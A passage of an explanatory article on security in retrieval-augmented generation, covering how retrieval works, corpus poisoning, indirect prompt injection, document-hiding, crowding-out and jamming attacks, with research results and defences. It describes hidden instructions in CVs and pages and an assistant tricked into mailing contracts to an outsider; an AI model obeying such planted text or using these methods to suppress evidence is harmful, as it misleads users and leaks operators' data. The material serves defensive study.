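# Trust boundaries in retrieval-augmented generation: omitted evidence, false evidence and hidden instructions

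## How a retrieval system turns a question into an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them, with the user's question, to a language model that writes the answer. Search products such as Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use RAG, as do assistants that answer employees' questions from company files. On its own, a language model has only the information that training stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. It lacks last week's news and a firm's contracts, and it sometimes makes up an answer. Retrieval helps with both problems, but it also lets anyone who can influence the documents, or how the system searches them, influence the answer without touching the model. Reliable evidence may fail to reach the model, false evidence may reach it, or a retrieved page may contain instructions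 that the model follows.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The paper counts it as an advantage that people can read and edit the document collection, which they can't do with a model's parameters. It also found that the documents largely determined the model's answers to questions about who held political office. The researchers listed 82 offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked one model who held each office, first using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then a 2018 copy. With the matching copy, the model named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong copy, it was right 12% of the time for 2016 and 4% for 2018.

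### Building the index

A RAG system does part of its work before anyone asks a question, in a phase that *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls offline indexing. This phase starts from the corpus, the collection of documents that the system will search. A corpus may be a company's files, a copy of Wikipedia or the web. It can also combine sources. For example, Microsoft's knowledge bases for business customers can draw on stored files, shared SharePoint folders and Bing's web results together.

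Software then splits each document into passages, the pieces that the system indexes, retrieves and shows to the model. Lewis and colleagues used 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with an overlap of 400, so that a sentence broken at the edge of one passage is usually whole in the next. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) describe the retriever that the first RAG system used. They removed tables, lists and fact boxes from Wikipedia before splitting it into passages, so a fact that appeared only in a table was missing from their index.

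The software also stores metadata about each passage, such as its source, author, date, caption and access rights. OpenAI lets developers attach up to 16 such attributes to a file and use them to restrict a search, for instance to a range of dates. The filter is applied before any texts are compared, so a file with a date outside the range is excluded however well its content fits the question.

Finally an encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages on similar subjects have embeddings that are close together. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per passage, and OpenAI's documentation for its Assistants interface gives a default of 256. Computing the embeddings beforehand makes it practical to search millions of passages, because the encoder then has to process only the question when a user asks it. The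 index can lag behind the files, and OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a deleted file for a short while.

### Forming the query

The simplest query is the question as the user typed it, but many products change it first. The search service in OpenAI's guide can shorten "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" to "primary office building height". In what Microsoft calls agentic retrieval, a language model uses the question and the conversation so far to write several narrower queries, which the system runs all at once. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews and AI Mode may also issue several related searches for one question, which Google calls query fan-out. With the tool in OpenAI's *File search* documentation, the model decides whether to search.

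So the system may compare the documents with words the user never typed. OpenAI and Microsoft let developers inspect the rewritten queries, but developers decide whether users see them.

### What the score measures

The retriever is the component that scores passages against the query and returns the best-scoring ones. In its usual form the score is

**s(q, d) = sim(E(q), E(d))**

where *q* is the query, *d* is a passage, *E* is the encoder and *sim* measures how close two lists of numbers are. A common choice for *sim* is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Another is cosine similarity, which is the same thing after scaling both lists to length one. Some retrievers have one encoder for queries and another for passages, but the principle does not change.

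OpenAI illustrates the effect with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no words with the question, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 28%. Keyword search would rank the moon cake sentence higher because it shares several words with the question.

The formula measures relevance (closeness of subject and wording), not truth, because of how the encoders were trained. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs on questions paired with passages, adjusting the encoders so that each question's embedding moved closer to that of its paired passage and away from those of other passages. For three of their five sets of questions, the paired passage was just the top keyword-search result that contained the answer. The encoders never received a signal about whether a passage was accurate, who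 wrote it or how old it was.

*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested whether retrievers can tell a true sentence from three copies that each have a single detail changed. Retrievers typically picked the true sentence 25% to 35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The language models from which developers had built those retrievers reached 60% to 70%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Wu and colleagues scored the language models by which sentence they assigned the highest probability and the retrievers by similarity to the prompt, but the retrievers' scores are low even without the comparison. In a second test, the best retriever had to choose from 1,000 sentences, 996 of them taken from other questions. Its accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%, although guessing would now succeed once in a thousand tries. This suggests that it was very good at finding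 the right subject but poor at telling a true sentence from its near-copies.

Even as a measure of relevance, the retrieval score is biased. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrievers give higher scores to passages that are short, match the question early or repeat its wording, so a passage without the answer can rank above one that contains it. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that retrievers also favour familiar answers. They gave eight retrievers pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer named, and checked which answer the underlying language model already favoured. The stronger that preference, the more the retrieval score favoured the sentence with the familiar answer (correlations from 0.21 to 0.52). Part of the effect remained even when that sentence was about a different relation, as if a question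 about someone's birthplace brought up a sentence about where they worked. The sentences were short and artificial, so the size of the effect in a real corpus is uncertain. The bias is a problem for questions whose answers have recently changed, because the familiar answer is then out of date.

### Merging, reranking and the cut

Many systems run keyword search alongside embeddings because each finds passages that the other misses. Karpukhin and colleagues tested both methods on questions that people had typed into Google. The top 20 results included a passage with the answer for 78.4% of questions with embeddings and 59.1% with BM25, a standard keyword formula. BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, on a different set of questions, written by people who had the passage in front of them and so reused its words.

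A common way to merge the two lists is reciprocal-rank fusion. In the version that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses, a passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the lists in which it appears, where r is its rank counted from zero. A passage in tenth place on both lists scores 2/69, or about 0.029. It ranks above a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other, which scores 1/60, or about 0.017.

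In many systems, a second, slower model called a reranker then reorders the retriever's results. The retriever encodes the query and passage separately, whereas the reranker reads both as one text and can pick up finer relationships between them. *PROD* (2022) calls this design a cross encoder. The reranker has to run once for every pair, which makes it impractical for millions of passages. In the fact-checking system just described, each search passes on at most 40 candidates. Rerankers do not check facts either. Those that Wu and colleagues tested sometimes did better than the retrievers but much worse than the language models they were built from.

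The system keeps the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k) and drops the rest, which then have no influence on the answer. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10. OpenAI's search returns 10 results by default, and developers can request up to 50. Keeping only the top k loses good evidence even when nobody interferes. When Lewis and colleagues ran their system on a fact-checking test, in 10% of cases the top ten articles included none that human annotators had marked as evidence. Raising k is at best a partial remedy. One of their two model variants kept improving as k grew, but the other peaked at 10 passages.

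### Context and answer

The model's context is all the text it receives at once: the developer's instructions, the question and the top-k passages. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the retrieved text end to end. Current systems involve more decisions, and Palanisamy and colleagues treat context construction as a separate stage. The system has to choose an order for the passages and, because space is limited, may have to shorten or drop some that survived the ranking.

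The model then writes its answer from the context and its parameters, and the user cannot see how much comes from each. On the Google questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the correct answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it, so those answers came from the parameters. Many products attach citations. OpenAI's file search names the files an answer draws on, but returns the retrieved passages only if the developer requests them.

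### An invented example

The following example and its scores are invented. A parent asks an assistant whether a certain child car seat has been recalled. The corpus holds five passages about the seat, and the system retrieves the three highest-scoring passages (k = 3).

| Passage | Score | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Regulator's recall notice | 0.82 | Yes |
| B. Maker's recall notice | 0.78 | Yes |
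| C. Shop page that does not mention the recall | 0.74 | Yes |
| D. Forum post on fitting the seat | 0.69 | No |
| E. Old favourable review | 0.61 | No |

The model reads A, B and C and answers yes, citing A and B. The answer is correct, though the system doesn't measure the authority of its sources. The regulator's notice ranks first because its wording is close to the question, and the shop page ranks third because it is about the same seat. A sixth passage that scored above 0.74 would replace C in the context.

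### How researchers measure attacks

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure. If an attacker wants the assistant to say "no recall" about ten seats and it does so for seven, the rate is 70%. If the system instead replies "I could not find out", the attack counts as a failure, even though the parent still does not learn of the recall. A system can also give a wrong answer without being attacked, so the rate is hard to interpret unless we also know how often the same wrong answer appears with no attack.

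A white-box attacker has access to the internals of the target models, such as their parameters, and a black-box attacker does not. Papers use these terms differently. Zou and colleagues apply them only to the retriever, and their black-box attacker cannot even send it queries. Their attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model in either setting. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. A defence tested only against non-adaptive attacks may have done well because the attacker did not know about it.

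### Who can write at each stage

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the pipeline into six stages, from outside sources to the delivered answer, and look for the points where an outsider can act. The table below divides the pipeline slightly more finely. Several of its rows contain a trust boundary, a point where data passes from parties the operator does not control into a part of the system that relies on it.

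| Stage | Who can write there | In the car-seat example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Website owners, Wikipedia editors, anyone who can save a file to a company's folders | Regulator, maker, shop, forum member, reviewer |
| Cutting and labelling | The operator; also a document's author, where the software copies the title, date or caption from the document | The date and publisher that each page states |
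| Embedding and indexing | The operator and the supplier of the encoder | The operator's choice of encoder |
| Query | The user, any model that rewrites the question, and anyone whose text is already in the conversation | The parent |
| Scoring, reranking and the cut | The operator, who sets k, filters and thresholds | k = 3 |
| Context | The operator, the user and the authors of the top-k passages | The parent, the regulator, the maker and the shop, alongside the operator's instructions |
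| Answer and citations | The model; the operator decides what to display | "Yes", with links to A and B |

Outsiders other than the user write directly only in the first two rows, but their text also affects later rows. The scores in the fifth row depend on how a page is worded, and in the sixth row the page's text appears in the same context as the operator's instructions.

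## What a trust boundary is and why retrieval needs its own

Security engineers use threat modelling to look for weak points before an attacker finds them. They draw a system's parts and the data that flows between them. At each trust boundary, where a part relies on data from outside the operator's control, they ask what a hostile sender could achieve and which check would prevent it.

When a customer types a product name into an online shop's search box, for example, the shop's software builds a database command in a language called SQL. If the software pastes the customer's text straight into the command, a customer can type something that the database will run as a command. Engineers call this SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, notes that one innocent-looking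 field can let an attacker copy or change a whole database. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the customer's text separate from the command so the database never interprets the text as a command.

The check has to cover every route by which outside text arrives. Suppose the shop protects its search box but pastes product names from a supplier's price list into the same kind of command. The supplier can then alter the command, even though a customer can't. Retrieved passages are like that price list because they come from other people and end up in the same prompt as the user's question.

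The case for checking retrieval separately has four premises:

1. People outside the operator's control can write to the corpus.
2. The retriever selects passages by relevance, not by truth or authority.
3. The model receives evidence and instructions as one stream of text.
4. Checks on the user's question and on the final answer do not examine the passages.

If all four premises hold, a stranger's text can reach the model and change the answer without being checked. There is a serious objection to each premise.

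### Outsiders can write to the corpus

When the corpus is the web, anyone with a website can add to it. An attacker targeting a particular assistant also needs to know which sources it searches. According to *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems (reproduced on its sister site, D3FEND), attackers can read the product's public documentation, or ask the assistant questions and note which sources it mentions.

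Many corpora are closed, though. A hospital's assistant might search only guidelines that the hospital's staff wrote and approved, and then it is hard to see who the outsider would be.

This objection is right about some systems, but probably fewer than it seems. Some closed corpora exist to hold documents from outsiders. For example, a hiring system stores applicants' CVs, and a mail assistant indexes messages from strangers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, names insiders and unverified data providers as sources of poisoned data in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, and adds that poisoning can be unintentional. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS catalogue, lists a demonstration from August 2024 in which the security firm PromptArmor extracted private data from Slack AI, an assistant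 for workplace chat.

Curation would also have to be close to perfect. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a public collection of 5,183 documents and 300 questions. For each question, they added one document that repeated the question and then continued with text from a benchmark of injected instructions. The added document ranked in the top ten for every question, and for 88.9% of questions on a second collection of 3,633 documents. There is also little research on curation as a defence. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on that stage.

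The premise mostly fails for a small corpus that only a few trusted people can add to. The remaining risks are honest mistakes and dishonest insiders.

### Relevance is not truth or authority

Wu and colleagues found that retrievers do little better than chance at telling a true sentence from a near-copy with one detail changed. A false document that fits the question can therefore rank as well as a true one. Sung and colleagues tested an extreme case by planting documents that contained only the question. With five of these per question, a pretrained embedding model put at least one in the top ten for every question in both collections. Ranking quality on the larger collection fell from 0.713 to 0.269 in nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents move towards the top.

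Retrieval depended on how well the documents matched the question, so adding the injected instructions made little difference. The retrieval rate stayed at 100% on the larger collection and fell to 98.8% on the smaller one.

An attacker will rarely know the exact question, but part of it may be enough. For each of 162 longer questions, the researchers used five documents that each contained two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its significant words. At least one of the five reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the questions, rising to 89.5% when the documents contained four words. These stress tests don't estimate how often such attacks happen, and because they stop at retrieval, they don't show how many answers would have changed.

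One objection is that a strong enough language model might recognize bad passages. In Wu and colleagues' tests, language models picked the true sentence far more often than the retrievers built from them did, and better models will probably catch more contradictions and implausible claims.

But a model cannot weigh evidence it never received. When Sung and colleagues planted five documents per question in a system that merged keyword and embedding search, the share of questions with any relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 54.7%. Some false claims also contain no clue that they are false. If a forged notice says that a manufacturer withdrew a recall last Tuesday, its wording may be flawless, and the model's training data is too old to contradict it. The model could look for the notice on the regulator's own site, but it would then be checking where the passage came from, which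 is the kind of check that a trust boundary for retrieval would require. Similarly, Xu and colleagues write that many existing defences look for passages that stand out, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus.

### Evidence and instructions arrive together

David C traces prompt injection to developers' habit of joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. The model has no such boundary. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, whereas a database engine processes commands and data differently. If a CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate, that line is part of the same text as the recruiter's request to assess the CV.

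Developers can mark passages as data, or train models to prioritise the operator's instructions. David C thinks such methods impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL. This argument rests on how the models work, so it gives a reason to doubt that any defence can be perfect but does not show how often attacks succeed against a good one.

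Retrieval needs separate treatment because prompt injection covers only instructions hidden in passages. In these attacks, known as indirect prompt injection, the model follows text in a retrieved document whose author has no authority to instruct it. A false recall notice, however, contains no instruction. A detector that searches passages for commands would not flag it, and a model that never obeyed a retrieved command could still repeat its claim. Neither defence would help if the genuine notice failed to reach the context. Xu and colleagues also conclude that detecting injections and training models to behave well can limit harm once the text has arrived, but that neither prevents corpus poisoning or manipulation of the search.

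### Checks on the question and the answer

Many products screen what users type, to catch abuse, and what the model writes, to catch harmful or private content. If a parent asks about a car seat recall and retrieval returns a false page instead of the regulator's notice, both screens can miss the problem. The question is harmless, and the answer, "No, there is no recall", contains nothing that a content filter would block. A stricter check that compares the answer with its sources would also pass it, because the false page supports it. An operator could run its filters on the retrieved passages too, which would be a check on retrieval, but this would find hidden commands more readily than false claims.

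But people also find false pages through ordinary search engines, and we don't usually conclude that their browsers need a new trust boundary. Why should a RAG system need one?

The problem is older than RAG, and human readers are not reliable judges of search results. Still, a person looking at a results page can see who published each item, notice that two of them disagree, and ignore an odd one. With RAG, the model reads the results and the user gets a single answer. Citations restore some of the opportunity to check, but only for users who open them. Users may also accept a claim from the assistant that they would doubt on an unknown website. MITRE D3FEND's *Retrieval Content Crafting* describes attackers who write content to be retrieved and to influence the user, and says that this abuses the user's trust in the system.

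Software can also read text that people can't see. A recruiter won't notice white text on a white background in a CV, but software that extracts the CV's text passes the hidden words to the model with everything else.

### Admission, order and authority

The argument does not establish what a check on retrieval should examine. Retrieval determines whether the model sees a passage, its position among the others, and how much authority it has.

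Admission is the decision whether a passage enters the context. Sung and colleagues tested a simple admission rule that rejects any document containing nearly all of the question's significant words. They designed the rule to stop planted documents that repeat the whole question, and it removed all of them. Stricter versions could also throw out much of the good evidence.

Planted documents can lower the ranking of relevant documents even when they rarely push them out of the results. In the merged search system, one planted document per question hardly affected whether a relevant document stayed in the larger collection's top ten (66.3% of questions before, 64.7% after). But nDCG fell from 0.465 to 0.328 because the relevant documents had moved down. A document that drops from second place to eighth is still in the top ten, but it is lost if the system keeps only five, and it is more likely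 to be cut when the system shortens its context to save space. Palanisamy and colleagues consider the ordering, shortening and displacement of evidence an important and understudied weak point.

Authority concerns how the system should treat a passage once the model has it, which depends on the purpose. A regulator's notice has authority on whether a recall exists. A shop page has some authority on the shop's prices and very little on safety. Neither has any authority to tell the assistant what to do. In a basic RAG system, no component decides what authority a passage has. The passages enter the context with equal standing, and the model weighs them in ways the operator did not specify. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant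 reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the operator would not give the stranger.

### Corrupted evidence and corrupted control

The evidence a model uses and the control over what it does can be corrupted separately. When the evidence is corrupt, the model still does the task it was given, but from false or incomplete material. When control is corrupt, someone other than the operator or the user decides what the task is.

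For corrupted control, David C recommends an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a component that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. For example, an assistant may be able to read an employee's files and send email, while an outsider can do neither. But the outsider can send a message asking for the latest contracts. If the assistant treats the message as an instruction, it will fetch the contracts and send them, without the outsider having to break into anything.

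David C argues that engineers cannot fully repair a language model the way they can repair an ordinary confused deputy, because the model is "inherently confusable". On this view, they should focus on limiting the damage, and the most important safeguards are ordinary software rules that restrict which actions the system can take, whatever the model writes. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

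This advice would mostly fail to protect the parent with the car seat. Even if engineers solved the control problem completely, so that no model ever followed an instruction in a passage, the false recall notice would still work, because it gives no instruction and only states something untrue. Restricting the assistant's tools would not help either, since the harm comes from the answer, which the assistant can give without tools. PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, depends on false claims of this kind.

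Having experts check every factual statement in the corpus would not be enough either. An accurate manual could still contain a hidden instruction for the model to send readers to a particular shop. An instruction is neither true nor false, so a fact-checker has no reason to reject it. An operator therefore needs to know whether a defence addresses false statements or hidden instructions before relying on it.

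Some attacks fall between false evidence and hidden instructions. MITRE D3FEND's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes text within one document that imitates a separate search result. When the system retrieves the document, the model treats that text as a second source. The forged entry may contain only a factual claim, so the evidence is corrupt. But the attack works for the same reason hidden instructions do, because the model can't distinguish the system's own formatting from an outsider's copy of it.

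### Where an attacker can act

The table below shows three possible effects of interference at each of four places where it can happen. Omission means that reliable evidence does not reach the model or does not affect the answer, and promotion means that false or misleading evidence ranks high enough for the model to use it. All the examples are invented and concern the car seat.

| Entry point | Omission | Promotion | Hidden instruction |
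|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Rewriting software drops the word "recall", so the search finds only reviews | A shared link opens the assistant with a question that quotes the title of a fake bulletin | None: words in the query do not come from a retrieved document |
| Ranking signal | False spam reports push the regulator's notice out of the top three | Paid links lift a page that denies the recall | None: a score contains no text for the model to read |
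| Metadata | The notice carries the wrong year, and a date filter excludes it | A forum post with "Regulator" in its author field passes a filter for official sources | A photo caption tells the model to recommend one shop |
| Passage text | Near-identical shop pages fill all three places | A page repeats the parent's question and answers "no recall" | Invisible text tells the model not to mention recalls |

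The two empty cells do not mean that the query or the ranking is safe. Manipulating either one can bring up a page that contains an instruction. Attackers can also combine entry points. PIDP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues mention, plants passages in the corpus and appends words to the query.

In the bottom row, omission is a side effect of promotion, because each page an attacker lifts into the top three pushes another out. The ATLAS catalogue also supports the metadata row. According to PromptRiskDB, attackers who forge an entry may be able to set its title, author and creation date.

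### How official and industry guidance classifies the risks

Security bodies recognise these risks but draw the lines between them in different places.

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models ranks "vector and embedding weaknesses" eighth. The entry lists five kinds of risk, and only data poisoning concerns false or malicious documents. Three are wholly or partly about leaks and access, such as one customer's documents turning up in another customer's answers, or an attacker reconstructing a text from its embedding. The last is that retrieval can change a model's manner, for example by making it less empathetic.

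The OWASP entry's example of data poisoning is a CV with an invisible instruction to recommend the candidate. David C uses almost the same CV as an example of indirect prompt injection. OWASP recommends checking every document before it enters the corpus and using software that detects hidden text. David C puts more weight on limiting what the system can do after the model has read the CV, which an operator could sensibly combine with OWASP's checks.

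OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of it, reports that vector and embedding weaknesses dropped to ninth with no change in scope. Prompt injection stayed first, data and model poisoning came fifth and misinformation seventh. A false document in a corpus could plausibly belong under data and model poisoning or misinformation. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, mentions poisoned retrieval results under vector and embedding weaknesses.

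According to Invicti, three quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents, so the order does not measure how often each attack occurs. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to good defences. That may be right, but the number would also be low if victims did not notice or report the attacks. Misinformation ranked much higher in the incident record than in the vote. The edition also maps its risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

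ATLAS classifies attacks by what the attacker does at each step, so it does not separate corrupted evidence from corrupted control. MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* covers false information, malicious instructions and forged entries in a single definition. PromptRiskDB shows that ATLAS places RAG poisoning under "persistence", which in MITRE ATLAS (2026) means keeping a foothold in a system over time. The label fits because a planted document can affect every later question that retrieves it. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* likewise covers both false information and instructions, when they reach an AI agent through one of its tools.

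Xu and colleagues' academic scheme comes closer to the distinctions drawn here. It classifies attacks separately by where they first act (the corpus, the search, the context or the confidentiality of the documents) and by their aim (to change an answer, prevent one or extract information). Under this scheme, only 5 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that interfere mainly with the search.

The ATLAS entries on RAG poisoning, crafted content and false entries define the attack by the content an attacker adds. They do not cover an attack that only keeps a true document from the model, although a parent who never hears of the recall is no better off than one who reads a false denial.

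## How reliable evidence is kept out of an answer

If the assistant doesn't mention a recall of the car seat, an attack may have kept the notice out of the answer, the search may have missed it, or there may be no notice to find. The parent can't tell which of these happened, and the operator often can't either.

### What counts as omission

Interference causes an omission when the corpus contains reliable evidence that the system would otherwise have retrieved and used.

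An ordinary retrieval error is one that would have left out the evidence even without an attack. Such errors are common. In the larger collection used by Sung and colleagues, merged search missed every relevant document for about a third of questions before the researchers planted anything. Answering "I don't know" is justified when the corpus has no reliable evidence on the question.

Researchers separate these cases by running the same question with and without the interference. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) counted an attack as successful only if the system answered the question before they added their document but not afterwards. They discarded between 7% and 51% of the questions, depending on the model, the retriever and the collection, because the system had not answered them even before the document was added.

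### Hiding a document

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants one document to stop appearing in search results. The attacker can read the document and add a few words to it, as a Wikipedia editor or a forum commenter can, but does not know what users will ask, which retriever the system uses or what else is in the corpus.

The method exploits the way embeddings of texts on the same subject cluster together. To check this clustering, the researchers had a language model write 240 texts on 24 topics and compared them using three retrievers. With one retriever, texts on chemical engineering had similarities of 0.67 to 0.90 with each other and at most 0.58 with texts on other topics. Some clusters were looser, and the similarity between two texts about action films could be as low as 0.37. An edit that pushes a document out of its cluster should move it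 away from every question on the subject, including questions the attacker cannot foresee.

Without access to the real retriever, the attacker works on a substitute model. A language model first writes several questions that the document could answer. Software then alternates between two steps. It changes the added words to make the document less similar to the sample questions, and it changes the sample questions to make them more similar to the document. Because the questions keep moving closer, the added words have to work against more than the few questions the attacker started with. In symbols, the attacker is looking for

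**min over d′ of [ max over x in X of sim(g(d′), g(x)) ]**

where *d′* is the edited document, *X* is the set of texts on its topic and *g* is the substitute model. The inner maximum finds the text on the topic that is closest to the edited document. If even that text is far away, the user's real question should be too.

Li and colleagues argue that the effect will carry over to other retrievers because any good retriever separates texts by topic. A document that has moved away from its topic on the substitute model should therefore also be off topic on the real retriever. Their argument implies that better retrievers are more vulnerable.

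The researchers added ten tokens to the end of every correct document in four collections, on economics, psychology, biology and robotics, and measured how often those documents still reached the top 50. The table gives the averages over the collections.

| Retriever | Recall in top 50, before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 0.442 | 0.375 | 15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.354 | 11% |
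| Jina Embeddings v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | 5% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 | 5% |
| Granite Embedding R2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | 1% |

The attack worked on most of the retrievers, but the effect was modest. The largest fall was on a retriever from the same family as the substitute model, a smaller Qwen1.5, so their similarity may explain some of it. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers trained it to resist injected text, though they have no direct evidence.

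They also tested the transfer argument. When the added words lowered a document's similarity to a question on the substitute model, they also lowered it on the real retriever in 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the collection. The similarity fell by 0.05 or more in at most 7.6% of cases. Smaller drops matter mainly for documents already close to the retrieval cutoff. The tests covered only retrieval, and many RAG systems keep far fewer than 50 passages, so the number of answers that would change is unknown.

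Adding text to a document doesn't always hide it. When the researchers simply asked a language model to write text that would push the document down, recall rose on all seven retrievers, probably because the new text was still on topic. But *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes an attack that was designed to raise a document's rank and failed at the first stage because the added text diluted the document's content. Li and colleagues suggest that honest edits could bury a document in a similar way. For example, a long, rambling comment thread under a product recall notice might be enough.

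A reranker can't bring back a document that the retriever has already dropped. In tests with two pairs of retriever and reranker, ranking quality fell in 23 of 24 comparisons. Screening the corpus for text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, did not help much either. Only 3% to 11% of the edited documents had a higher perplexity than the hundredth-highest in the original corpus of about 50,000 documents. Li and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies to their attack. Most defences inspect the passages that the retriever returns, which don't include the hidden document.

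That is a fair criticism of defences that begin after retrieval, but checking edits looks more promising. The added words raised every document's perplexity above that of its earlier version. In the sample the researchers print, a biology article ends in a string of unrelated programming terms, which a moderator would probably delete. An operator who kept old versions could compare each edited document with its earlier version before indexing it. An attacker who knew about this check might choose more natural words, and Li and colleagues did not test whether those would still work.

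In the car-seat example, suppose that both recall notices are on pages where the public can comment. A hostile comment lowers the score of the regulator's notice (A) from 0.82 to 0.60. The model then receives B, C and D, which still include the maker's recall notice (B). If a second comment lowers B to 0.58, the model receives C, D and E, which are a shop page, a forum post about fitting the seat and an old review. All three are genuine, but none mentions the recall. These invented drops in score are much larger than the usual shifts in Li and colleagues' tests, but smaller drops would be enough if the scores were closer together.

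### Crowding it out

An attacker who can't edit the reliable document can plant passages that outrank it. Because k is fixed, each planted passage that enters the top k pushes another out. If one planted page about the car seat scores above 0.82, it displaces only the shop page. A second displaces the maker's notice, and a third displaces the regulator's. The planted pages don't have to say anything false. Three pages about washing the seat cover would work if they matched the parent's question closely enough.

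Sung and colleagues measured this effect on retrieval alone. They varied the text of the planted documents, the number planted per question (one, three or five), how much of the question the attacker knew, and whether the attacker targeted one question or all of them. Their larger collection, SciFact, contains scientific abstracts and claims to check against them, and the smaller, NFCorpus, covers nutrition and medicine.

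Five planted documents make up only 0.1% of SciFact. When each of them repeated the question and added further text, all five reached the top ten for every question in the merged search system. Most questions that had a relevant document in the top ten kept one, but ranking quality (nDCG) fell from 0.465 to 0.183, partly because nDCG drops as relevant documents move down the list. If a question has one relevant document, at rank r, its score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which falls by almost two thirds, from 1 to 0.36, when that document moves from first place to sixth. The measured fall was about 61%, which suggests that the planted documents usually ranked above the evidence. If so, a system that kept five passages instead of ten would have given the model almost nothing but planted text.

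The damage grew when the researchers planted five documents for every SciFact question at once, 1,500 in total, or 22% of the enlarged corpus. On average, 6.3 of the top ten results were planted documents, some written for other questions. Only 41.0% of questions still had a relevant document in the top ten. An attacker who floods a subject can therefore damage the results for questions that none of the planted documents target.

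One defence is to filter out documents that repeat too much of the question. With no attack under way, Sung and colleagues' filter lowered ranking quality from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. Questions in NFCorpus have only 2.5 significant words on average, so a good document can easily contain all of them. The filter was also less effective against planted documents that contained just four words from the question. A much stricter setting kept nearly all of these out, but reduced ranking quality without an attack to 0.082 on SciFact and 0.065 on NFCorpus.

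At that setting, the filter itself omits evidence, and filters that work after retrieval can do the same. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that TrustRAG, a defence that discards suspicious passages, greatly reduces usefulness on questions that depend on retrieval.

Sung and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a reranking method that lowers the scores of results that resemble those already chosen. It raised ranking quality under attack from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, but at least one planted document remained in the top ten for every question.

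### Jamming the model

In a jamming attack, the attacker adds a document that makes the model decline to answer, which works even when the reliable passages reach the model. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a business might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, or a person might use it to suppress news of a criminal record. Users are accustomed to refusals, and a refusal contains no claim that they could check against other sources, as they could with a wrong answer.

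The assumed attacker can add one document, called a blocker, and edit it repeatedly. The attacker can also query the system as often as needed and knows the exact wording of the target question, but doesn't know which retriever or language model the system uses or how many documents it retrieves (k).

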